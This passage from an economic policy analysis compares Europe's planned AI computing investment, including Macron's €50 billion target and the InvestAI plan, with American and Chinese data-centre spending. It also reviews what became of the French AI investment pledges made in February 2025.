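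The evidence on AI is weaker than it looks, because Gupta compares investment of €7.9 billion to €9 billion in 2019 with a target of €20 billion a year that applied only after 2020. For 2018 to 2020 the Commission wanted €20 billion in total, or a little under €7 billion a year, so Europe was ahead of schedule in 2019. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, nevertheless concluded in 2024 that the EU had had little success in developing its AI ecosystem, and that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

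The Chips Act is a better example, but it suggests that raising the money may not be enough. The Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of a planned €86 billion, or 5 per cent, and depended on governments and companies for the rest. It credits the act with €80 billion of investment, so most of the money appears to have come. But Europe wanted 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030, and the Commission forecast only 11.7 per cent, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. Other countries were building chip factories too. STEF could likewise raise its €50 billion and still leave Europe further behind if American companies invest faster.

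Intel's abandoned factory at Magdeburg is the most troubling precedent for the gigafactories. Germany had promised almost €9.9 billion for a project of about €30 billion, nearly the same sums as in the gigafactory call. Intel still withdrew in 2025, when its finances worsened. Splitting the money among several sites and developers reduces this risk, because Europe would lose only one data centre if a company withdrew.

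The successes Gupta cites also have limits. The JUPITER supercomputer cost around €500 million, while the lowest estimate for a gigawatt is about 60 times as much. In batteries, a guaranteed market brought factories to Europe, but Asian manufacturers supplied most of the new capacity. Guaranteed demand for AI computing could have the same result if Microsoft or Amazon supplied the computing. Rules that favour European suppliers could prevent this, but they would probably raise the price.

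The Commission says public money should act as a "catalyst to crowd in private capital". Without private capital, governments would need to find about seven times the planned amount to build a €50 billion STEF, just when several of them want to cut the EU budget. Private investors can also be better at rejecting bad projects, provided they lose their own money when they are wrong.

That argument is stronger for shares in a growing company than for a data centre, whose lenders want committed customers. The gigafactory call does more than STEF to meet that need, because public funders receive computing time for their money. But most of the call's public money depends on a budget that does not yet exist.

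## How does the European sum compare with American and Chinese spending?

The €50 billion that Macron wants for computing comes to about $10.8 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. In 2026, five American companies will spend about 73 times that annual amount on data centres and other lasting assets, and Chinese companies will spend about 13 times that amount on AI infrastructure. A broader European total that includes private pledges narrows both gaps but leaves Europe far behind the United States.

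### Rules for a fair comparison

People often compare a five-year European total with a single year of American spending, which makes Europe's annual spending look five times as large as it is. Even the annual average may understate the pace of Macron's plan, because his deadline requires most of the money early. If Europe spent the whole €50 billion in the 25 months between his statement and the deadline, the rate would be €24 billion a year.

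A comparison with American figures from 2025 would also be badly out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The American sums also cover money that companies have already spent or have told shareholders they expect to spend in the coming months. The sum that Njeh reports from Macron is only an estimate of need, so any comparison between the two assumes that Europe will spend the full amount.

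Private companies pay for nearly all of the American total, while Macron's €50 billion would probably combine public and private money. Comparing only the EU's public contribution with American corporate spending would therefore understate European investment.

The American totals overstate AI spending by an unknown amount, because the companies' annual guidance does not separate AI from other uses. Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65 per cent. Cloud data centres also run ordinary websites and payrolls.

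The exchange rate affects the comparison least. At the rate ABC News used in July, about $1.14 per euro, Macron's annual sum would be $11.4 billion instead of $10.8 billion.

### What five American companies are spending

| Company | Latest reported quarter | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
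| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 |

The first four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. At their third-quarter pace, they spend Macron's five-year sum in about 24 days. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the cut to other companies' late delivery of computing capacity, and reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

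Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures do not match the calendar year. It spent $55.7 billion in its last full year, according to Stan's *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (2026), and $28.5 billion in the next three months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). A year at that later pace would cost $114 billion. The five companies' total is about $786 billion, even with the lower, older figure for Oracle and the middle of the range for the other four.

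Other estimates are close to this. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion. These estimates probably draw on much the same company guidance, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

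The companies have so far promised to spend more in 2027 without giving amounts. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant rise. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars, and Moody's expects its six companies to spend close to that. Macron's annual sum would then be about 1 per cent of the American total.

Contracts already cover much of this future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, 17 times Macron's €50 billion. The six companies in the Moody's report had also signed more than $820 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. In early December, only about €2 billion of public money in the main European programmes was identifiably committed.

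The totals may still leave out some construction. Meta owns a 20 per cent stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80 per cent, so that money does not appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

### Borrowing and share sales

American technology companies long paid for their data centres from profits, with plenty left over. Rhodium Group found that the five companies' free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell from $191 billion in all of 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They made up for it by borrowing, and their net cash from debt rose from $90 billion to $163 billion over the same periods.

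The Bank of England noted in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and warned of risks to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). That year's bonds would total more than five times the amount Macron wants to mobilise over five years.

The AI laboratories raise money separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took in about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. GMT Eight's *Global AI Investment* (2026) puts OpenAI's financing at $122 billion and Anthropic's at $30 billion, which would account for most of the total.

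Anthropic then went public on 19 November. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, which made it the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the end of the first day, the company's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion. The share price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above that, according to Fortune.

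Anthropic's share offering was worth about €75 billion, or about 1.5 times Macron's five-year sum for European computing. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, one twenty-fifth as much as Anthropic.

Adding these sums to the capital expenditure in the table would count many of the same chips twice. A laboratory such as Anthropic spends much of its money renting computing power from companies like Amazon and Google, which have already counted the cost of the data centres.

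### American data centres in Europe

The $786 billion covers what the five companies build worldwide, including in Europe, but the companies do not give the European share in their guidance. Microsoft said in January 2025 that more than half of its $80 billion annual spending on AI data centres would go to the United States, with the rest going to other countries. Google announced in November 2025 that it would invest €5.5 billion in Germany by 2029.

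If 10 per cent of the American total went to Europe, it would come to $79 billion a year, more than seven times the annual sum Macron wants to spend. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but any share above 1.4 per cent would exceed Macron's sum.

Whether this counts as European investment depends on its purpose. An American data centre near Frankfurt adds to the EU's computing capacity, pays local taxes, employs electricians and responds quickly to customers. But it does little for the independence that Macron wants, and it adds to the EU's dependence on American providers. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, according to a Commission report cited by ABC News. The report warned that this dependence exposes European data to access from abroad and puts the continuity of services at risk.

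### What Chinese companies are spending

Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's largest cloud business, spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, together spent 131.9 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), so Tencent spent about 81 billion yuan ($12 billion). At that pace, the two companies would together spend $79 billion in a year.

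One quarter's spending may not be typical, however. In the second quarter, Alibaba had spent more, at 67.7 billion yuan, and Tencent much less, at 52.8 billion, according to Caixin Global. Large deliveries of chips probably explain part of the difference.

Alibaba is spending faster than it pledged, which seldom happens with European pledges. In February 2025 it announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan over three years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That averages about 127 billion a year. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 and another 118 billion in the next six months, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

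ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the largest Chinese spender, but it is not publicly listed and does not publish accounts as Alibaba and Tencent do. Crowdfund Insider reports that it plans capital expenditure of up to $70 billion. If that is for a single year, it is about half of the Chinese total.

Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capital expenditure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), with ByteDance's enlarged plan contributing most to the growth. It forecasts $193 billion for 2027. Moody's expects about $140 billion in 2026, most of which has already been spent, but only $165 billion in 2027.

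China is catching up with the United States in relative terms. BOFIT cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American data-centre investment was about ten times China's in 2025. On the 2026 figures, it is less than six times China's. The gap in dollars is still growing because American companies started from a much larger base.

Chinese companies also have trouble paying for their plans. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, Rhodium Group found. The revenue of Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of the year's spending, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects financing to hold China back more than chip shortages in the long run.

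Chinese companies can still raise large amounts by European standards. In August, Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of shares to fund its AI strategy, almost as much as Macron's annual sum for the whole of Europe. In October, the AI laboratory DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*), but its founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

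Figures for private investment in AI companies make China look weaker than this. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, Stan reports. Such figures leave out what Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres and much of the state's support. They also vary by source. PitchBook (2026), which tracks venture capital, counts $9.1 billion for Chinese AI companies from January to 12 April 2026, while Bamboo Works gives $16.2 billion for the first quarter alone.

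### The Chinese state's contribution

The best-known Chinese state figure is 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) for a five-year plan to build a national network of data centres. Bloomberg reported it as news in June 2026, but officials had already projected the amount in January 2025, according to Trivium China (2026), a firm that analyses Chinese policy. The figure covers total investment, so it presumably includes much of what companies would spend anyway. Trivium China puts it at about $60 billion a year and calls it "peanuts" beside American spending. Macron's sum is less than a fifth of that.

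The Chinese government also has dedicated funds. The third phase of its national chip fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan of registered capital. If the fund invested all of that over five years, it would spend about $10 billion a year on chip-making alone, nearly the same as Macron's sum. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. The chip fund is one of the AI fund's investors, so adding the two amounts would count some money twice.

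China's government guidance funds are much larger. These state-backed funds buy shares in companies and try to attract private investors, much as the EU hopes to do with its Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. Their commitments totalled 7.7 trillion yuan over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That averages about $57 billion a year, but the total covers every industry the government favours, from electric cars to medicines.

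Much of the Chinese state's help never appears as spending. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that the government increasingly relies on targeted credit, tax incentives and public purchasing rules, which spread the cost across companies and banks. A cheap loan from a state bank can matter as much to a data centre as a grant, even though it costs the budget nothing when the bank makes it.

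Public and private spending are much harder to separate in China than in the United States. Rhodium Group's survey of 13 Chinese companies includes the state-controlled China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Their data centres count as corporate investment, although the government can influence what they build.

### Why the Chinese totals are uncertain

Analysts' estimates for 2025 differed widely even when the year was nearly over. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports the lowest of the following figures, from UBS Securities. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* reports the highest, from Bank of America. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites research led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University.

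| Estimate for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UBS Securities | 400 billion yuan ($57 billion) | Leading internet companies |
| Moody's | $65 billion | Leading technology companies |
| Zhang Yu and colleagues | 490 billion yuan ($69 billion) | Technology companies and three state telecoms operators |
| Bank of America | Up to 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) | AI capital expenditure in China as a whole |

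Much of the spread comes from which spenders each analyst includes. A count of internet companies alone leaves out telecoms operators, and adding those still leaves out local governments. According to a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), many local governments are using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres, hoping that AI can replace the property business that used to support their budgets. If a city pays for the building and a company buys the chips, the company's accounts show only part of the cost.

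Capital expenditure can also leave out prepayments and rent. Rhodium Group found that Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as its capital expenditure. Tencent recorded these payments as operating cash flow. Chinese companies also rent foreign chips in data centres abroad, and rent is usually a running cost, so their capital expenditure can understate the computing power they are paying for.

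Land and construction are cheaper in China, so a Chinese company can build a megawatt of capacity for less than an American one. The gap in capacity between the two countries is therefore smaller than the gap in spending. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data centres and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Caixin Global. The United States had less than twice China's capacity, although American companies were investing about ten times as much. But the capacity figures include ordinary data centres that both countries built over many years, so they do not show that China gets five times as much AI computing for its money. China also has much cheaper electricity than the EU.

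Chips, however, reduce what Chinese spending buys. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their capital expenditure on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs. American export controls keep them from buying the best ones, and less capable chips provide less computing for the same money. The controls can also hold spending down, because a company that cannot get chips has no reason to finish the data centre that would house them. Rhodium Group says this is why Tencent's capital expenditure drifted lower in 2025.

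The controls tightened in November, when Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, Stan reports. By 2 December, the day of the Tech Creators summit, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The $193 billion forecast for 2027 dates from September, before this change. Chinese companies may now spend less, or spend as much and get less computing for it.

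### Macron's sum against both

Macron's €10 billion a year is about 0.05 per cent of the EU's GDP of roughly €18.5 trillion. China's $139 billion is nearly 0.7 per cent of its GDP, and the American $786 billion is about 2.5 per cent of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. American spending is 73 times Macron's sum in absolute terms and about 47 times as a share of GDP. Adjusting for GDP makes little difference to the Chinese comparison, because the Chinese and EU economies are of similar size at market exchange rates.

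The faster rate of €24 billion a year would narrow the gap more, but the United States would still spend 30 times as much as Europe, and China five times as much. Europe could not sustain that rate because the €50 billion would run out at the end of 2028.

To match China's spending on AI infrastructure as a share of GDP, Europe would have to spend about €123 billion a year. Matching the American share would take about €470 billion a year, more than nine times Macron's entire five-year sum.

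### A wider European total

Macron's sum covers only part of what Europeans might invest. The broadest official figure is the €200 billion that the Commission hoped to mobilise for AI when it launched its InvestAI programme in February 2025. Private investors, some of them American, had earmarked €150 billion of it for the following five years. Spread over the same five years, the full amount would come to €40 billion a year. American companies would still spend 18 times as much, and Chinese companies about three times as much.

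Foreign investors have also announced large projects. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reports that France received more than €110 billion in such pledges at the 2026 Choose France summit, an annual event for foreign investors. The Japanese group SoftBank accounts for up to €75 billion of this. Chang adds that officials and investors expect the electricity grid and permits to cause delays. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives a lower total of €93 billion for the summit.

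The French pledges also seem to leave out most of the chips. Together the projects should add about 10 gigawatts of capacity at €11 billion per gigawatt, little more than the cost of the building, power and cooling. Unless the investors have far cheaper suppliers than everyone else, that would leave very little for computing equipment. American capital expenditure, by contrast, is mostly for equipment. Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking.

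Tenants would have to fill those buildings with chips, which would cost another €200 billion to €380 billion for 10 gigawatts. The most likely tenants are large American cloud companies, since few others can afford this. Their spending on chips would then count toward the American total, even though the chips would be in northern France.

The most generous European figure is €410 billion, which combines the €200 billion, the French pledges, Macron's €50 billion and the other €50 billion planned for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. It is useful only as an upper limit, because these amounts overlap and are unlikely to be paid in full within five years.

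| European sum | Per year | Share of EU GDP | American spending in 2026 | Chinese spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macron's €50 billion over five years | €10 billion | 0.05% | 73 times as much | 13 times as much |
| Macron's €50 billion in 25 months | €24 billion | 0.13% | 30 times | 5 times |
| InvestAI's €200 billion over five years | €40 billion | 0.22% | 18 times | 3 times |
| All the pledges, overlaps included | €82 billion | 0.44% | 9 times | 1.6 times |

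The table keeps American and Chinese spending at the 2026 level, although both will probably rise in 2027. If European spending stayed flat, it would fall further behind each year.

Measuring capacity instead of money avoids some of these problems. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to have 100 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and China 67. To get there, the United States would add almost 10 gigawatts a year and China almost 8. Macron's target is about half a gigawatt a year, a twentieth of the American rate. If investors delivered the French projects in five years, those projects would add 2 gigawatts a year, a fifth of the American rate and a quarter of the Chinese one. So Europe could do fairly well at attracting data centres while owning few of the chips in them.

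### Which conclusions hold

The American lead holds under any reasonable choice of exchange rate, year or definition. Even if only the cloud division's share of Amazon's spending counted, and half of the remaining American total had nothing to do with AI, American spending would still be about $354 billion a year. On an annual basis, that would be 33 times Macron's sum and four times the inflated European total of €410 billion. As a share of GDP, it would be more than twice the inflated total.

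China also spends far more each year than Macron's sum would provide. Even the lowest estimate for 2025, $57 billion, is five times his annual amount and more than twice the faster rate of €24 billion a year. Chinese spending has roughly doubled since then.

China's lead over Europe as a whole is less certain. On most estimates, it disappears if every European pledge becomes real spending and Chinese companies invest no more than they did in 2025. Neither is likely, but if Europe delivered even half of what it has announced, its spending would be much closer to China's than to that of the United States. That result would also depend on counting American and Japanese money as European, which is reasonable when comparing where companies invest but not when comparing who controls the computing.

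## What became of the investment promised in Paris in February 2025?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron presented €109 billion of AI investment for France alone. By early December 2026, the largest project faced legal challenges and the developer of another had left the country. The clearest result was Mistral's data centre south of Paris, which has a planned capacity of 44 megawatts. Large data centres take years to build, so the rest of the money may still come, but after 22 months little of it has visibly produced working computers.

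### What the €109 billion contained

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said the summit had "confirmed" private French and foreign investments for "the years to come". He gave no end date.

"Confirmed" was too strong a word for the largest investment. Silicon UK's *Macron Shares Deepfakes As AI Summit Begins* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates would provide €50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. But Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes this as "potential financing" of up to €50 billion, and the French presidency gave a range starting at €30 billion. If the UAE invested €30 billion, it would still meet its commitment, but the total would fall to €89 billion.

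The Canadian investment company Brookfield offered to invest €20 billion by 2030, most of it in one AI data centre. Other investors offered about €39 billion in total, and O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's *AI Summit For Action Day 1* lists Amazon among them. Fluidstack, a cloud company that signed a memorandum for a gigawatt of capacity in France, estimated the first phase at €10 billion.

In return for the investment, Macron offered investors 35 sites, plentiful electricity and fast permits. He promised to treat data centres as France had treated the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed timetable, simpler procedures and one person in charge. He also admitted that France and Europe were "most of the time too slow".

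### The comparison with Stargate

Macron called the sum the French equivalent of Stargate, the plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. In his speech, he said the scale was "exactly the same" when comparing the two countries as markets.

Macron was right about the totals. The €109 billion promised was worth about $112 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The United States had about five times as many people as France, so a French equivalent of the $500 billion Stargate project would have cost $100 billion. Scaled by the size of the economy instead, it would have cost $54 billion, since the American economy was a little over nine times as large as the French one.

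The comparison with Stargate is weaker when the pace of spending is considered. Stargate's backers planned to spend $125 billion a year for four years. To match that per person, France would have had to spend $25 billion a year, which would use up its $112 billion in about four and a half years. Macron's claim therefore holds only if investors spend everything by mid-2029, and Brookfield's own deadline was later than that.

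Macron's comparison also set all of France's announced investment against Stargate, which was only one American project. In February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were planning to invest about $320 billion that year. Adjusted for France's smaller population, that equals about $64 billion in a single year, more than half of the French total.

Stargate was also only a pledge at that point, but it moved faster. Its first site, at Abilene in Texas, was running AI chips by September 2025. The French project closest to it in size did not have a grid contract until January 2026.

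### Fouju, Bosquel and Bruyères-le-Châtel

The Emirati money is meant for Campus IA at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Fouju has 650 inhabitants, and the project would cost €50 billion, according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report carried by Terra Daily. Some residents hope for an economic benefit, while others worry about disruption. The regional environment authority called the scale of the campus "extraordinary".

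The €50 billion figure is plausible because the site could eventually draw 1,400 megawatts, enough for about one gigawatt of computing equipment plus its cooling. At the prices used earlier for Macron's 2028 target, that would cost €31 billion to €49 billion to build. The figure therefore probably includes the chips, unlike many French data-centre pledges.

The local branch of France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, is campaigning against the project. Its GreenVoice petition, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, describes a complex of 11 data centres that would use the entire output of a nuclear power station. One large reactor would be a fairer comparison, since French nuclear stations have at least two, but that is still a lot of electricity for a single customer.

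By 23 October 2026, opponents had filed six legal challenges, according to Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. Atlantico's opinion piece *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026) argues that the challenges are blocking the project. In France, a challenge to a permit does not stop construction unless a judge orders a halt. But banks usually wait to lend until the courts have dealt with such cases, because a developer who loses may have to change or demolish the building. Six challenges can therefore delay a project of this size even if they all fail.

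Even without the challenges, the campus could not be running at scale yet, because the grid operator RTE promised the first large connection only for the end of 2027.

| Project | Amount announced | Progress by early December 2026 | Computing capacity running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus IA, Fouju | €30–50 billion from the Emirates | Grid contract signed, six legal challenges | None on the new grid connection |
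| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | Company adding to its French spending | No figure reported |
| Fluidstack, Bosquel | €10 billion for the first phase | Developer gone, SoftBank has the site | None |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Several billion euros | Chips financed, outside customers since March | Up to 44 megawatts planned, filled in stages |

Brookfield's progress is the hardest to judge. Stanciuc reported in June 2026 that the company was increasing its spending on French data centres. It already owned Data4, which runs data centres in France, so it can expand existing sites without the years of preparation that Fouju needs. It can also count ordinary cloud capacity towards an AI pledge.

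Fluidstack's departure removed about 9 per cent of the €109 billion. Its planned site at Bosquel, where no data centre has opened yet, is now part of SoftBank's announcement. That announcement includes about €45 billion for a first phase of 3.1 gigawatts. Adding the 2025 and 2026 pledges together therefore counts Bosquel twice.

Mistral, which announced its own data centre in the week of the 2025 summit, has delivered the most visible result. It avoided the slowest part of the work by using a building that another company had already put up. At the chip prices used earlier, the data centre's 44 megawatts of computing equipment and its building are worth about €1.4 billion, a little over 1 per cent of the €109 billion promised. The share actually spent is higher, because total spending also includes land, design work and expansions by Amazon, Brookfield and others.

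The Fouju project, Campus IA, may also overlap with Macron's appeal of November 2026. He asked then for one gigawatt and about €50 billion, the same figures as for the Emirati project in 2025, and Mistral is a partner in both plans. If Campus IA counts towards the new target, part of the November request repeats the 2025 pledge with a new deadline.

### Official and independent counts

The French presidency gave a first, partial tally in May 2025 at the Choose France summit for foreign investors, saying that about €17 billion of the money promised in February had become specific projects. That was 16 per cent of the total after three months, which was a reasonable start, although the projects were still far from finished.

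Later government totals combine the AI money with other investment. On 23 November 2026, at an edition of Choose France for domestic investment, the government presented 273 investments worth €42.5 billion across all sectors of the economy. Only 81 of them, worth €14.9 billion, or just over a third of the total, were new, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026).

The largest data-centre item in that announcement was a €3 billion joint venture between the French telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison. It would use Orange's existing sites and aim for 400 megawatts. A smaller company, Calcore, plans to spend €110 million on a data centre in Normandy that would buy electricity from a nearby biomass plant. The government's documents do not give the Normandy data centre's computing power or opening date.

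The best-known independent figure comes from Trendeo, a French firm that tracks investment and jobs. It counted €67 billion of data-centre investment in 2025 and only 2,800 jobs, according to *Data centers* (Montor, 2026). The €67 billion is probably the value of projects that companies announced, and can hardly be money spent that year. It would have been more than a tenth of everything that companies, households and the state invest in France annually, and builders had not started on the largest sites.

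By Trendeo's figures, each job requires about €24 million of investment. Montor also reports that the industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030, which would take €1.2 trillion at that ratio. The industry may be counting the many construction workers, who leave when the building is finished.

Trendeo's review of the first half of 2026 found the same pattern. Data centres attracted most of the investment while announcements of new factories became scarce, according to Banque des Territoires' *Énergie, datacenters* (2026). Trendeo still sees this as an opportunity for France, which is fair if French companies use the computing, although a data centre does little for a region that has lost a factory.

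The public works industry expects less building than the pledges suggest. Its federation, the FNTP, estimates that investors will spend €43 billion on data-centre infrastructure in France between 2025 and 2035, according to ConstructionBTP's *La FNTP estime à 43 Mds€ les investissements consacrés aux infrastructures* (2026). If this covers buildings, power and cooling but no chips, it would pay for about four gigawatts. Foreign investors alone pledged about ten gigawatts in 2026. The federation's members would earn money from a boom, so they have no obvious reason to underestimate the spending.

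### The gigawatt of nuclear power

France also promised in February 2025 to supply one gigawatt of nuclear power for AI, with a first deadline at the end of 2026. Fluidstack's project was closely tied to this pledge, and its memorandum required only the first 250 megawatts by then. Even that will be late, because Fluidstack has left the project and RTE's nearest equivalent, the 240 megawatts for Fouju, should arrive a year after the deadline.

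The lines and substations needed to bring power to each site were not ready. A lack of reactors explains little of the delay, because France has electricity to spare. Macron told the summit that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. "Plug, baby, plug," he said, "it's ready." He overstated the share of nuclear power, at more than 75 per cent when it was about two-thirds in 2024, but the surplus was real.

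Data-centre developers have reserved far more power in France than the pledge requires, but reserving power does not fulfil the pledge. The reservations equal 24 per cent of France's installed nuclear capacity, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Latombe and Chatelain, 2026), the report of a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. France has about 63 gigawatts of reactors, so the reservations come to about 15 gigawatts.

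A reservation gives a developer the right to draw power later. Many developers may never use that right, but their reservations can keep others waiting. Latombe and Chatelain consider the national supply of electricity sufficient but warn of local congestion that brings data centres into conflict with other users trying to cut their emissions. A steelworks or chemical plant switching from gas to electricity, for example, may need the same substation as a data centre. The government could free capacity by cancelling reservations when developers miss agreed milestones, which would also show which pledges were serious.

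### InvestAI

The European Commission announced its €200 billion InvestAI plan on 11 February 2025, the day after Macron's speech. Private investors would contribute €150 billion over five years, and the Commission promised to add the other €50 billion.

If investors and the EU had spent the money at an even pace, they would have spent about €73 billion by early December 2026. No public tally shows whether they have. The private part is especially hard to check because the investors set aside money for AI opportunities in Europe without naming the projects. An investment fund that buys a German software company with a few AI products could count the whole purchase. Some of the money may also be counted in the €109 billion promised for France.

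The call for gigafactory bids opened almost 18 months after the announcement, because the EU first had to change the rules for its joint supercomputer programme. In the meantime the plan grew from four sites to as many as seven, and from €20 billion to €30 billion.

The public part of InvestAI has moved slowly for ordinary legal reasons, and it is too early to call it a failure. But companies buying AI computing cannot wait for the EU's timetable. Snabe, the EU's AI envoy, estimated that Europe had at most 18 months left to narrow its gap with competitors, which is as long as the delay before bidding.

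### Who owns and uses the data centres

Much of the promised investment is foreign, so it matters who would control the computing if all of it were made. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026), citing the National Assembly inquiry, reports that non-European companies account for more than 90 per cent of the electrical capacity reserved for French data-centre projects. It also cites a Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65 per cent of Europe's data centres by 2028.

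Ownership has several layers, with different risks. An investor who owns the building collects rent and can refuse to expand. The operator controls the machines and can cut a customer off. The customer decides what the chips compute, and the chip supplier can withhold replacements. Campus IA is hard to classify because it involves an Emirati investor, a French state bank, a French AI company and an American chip designer.

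The operator is usually the most important of these for sovereignty. American authorities can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, and a government order can force it to suspend a service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. An Emirati or Japanese landlord would find it much harder to obtain data or suspend a service if a European company ran the computers. For the same reason, a French-owned building full of Microsoft's servers would do little for French independence.

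Even a European operator may sell its capacity to American companies. Mistral has sold capacity to Microsoft, although it is the company that Macron's plan is meant to strengthen. It was worth more than €21 billion by September, according to La Clé Publique.

Full independence is unrealistic. Hiver (2026) points out in *«On ne sera jamais 100% indépendants»* that the materials for a data centre come from all over the world, wherever it is built. The researcher Julien Nocetti told Kloetzli that sovereignty means controlling one's most critical dependencies, and that nationalising all the infrastructure would be an illusion. By his definition, France could accept foreign-owned data centres and foreign chips for most purposes but insist on European operators for hospitals, ministries and defence.

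The inquiry made 18 recommendations, including an immediate moratorium on new data centres for the American cloud giants, according to Musset (2026), in *Cloud*. Batiactu's *Un moratoire sur les data centers étrangers préconisé par les députés* (2026) reports that the inquiry also found that foreign data centres bring too little to the French economy. The two articles describe the moratorium differently, which matters for Campus IA. The project has an Emirati investor, so a ban on all foreign data centres could stop it, while a ban limited to American cloud companies could spare it.

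There is a good case for a narrow moratorium where grid capacity is scarce, since each American project there can delay a European one. But a nationwide moratorium would drive away the tenants most able to pay. SoftBank, for example, would have trouble filling more than three gigawatts with European customers. Parliamentary inquiries cannot impose their recommendations, so the decision lies with the government and parliament.

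Discontent has spread beyond the left. Christophe Gomart, a retired general and conservative member of the European Parliament, said that Europe had become "a digital colony of the United States" (Poussart, *Data centers*, 2026). He was speaking in a television debate, introduced by Poussart's article on 5 December, that also covered public anger over the land, water and electricity that data centres need. Euronews' *Europe’s data centre boom faces growing backlash from locals* (2026) had described similar opposition across Europe on 30 November.

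### The government's reply

Ministers deny that more data centres must mean more dependence. Economy minister Roland Lescure told the Senate in June 2026 that digital sovereignty would be essential for France in the coming months and years. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, has called it the guiding principle of her work and argues that France cannot stop AI and must therefore master it. Kloetzli, who quotes both, considers such language a smokescreen for projects that mainly serve American companies.

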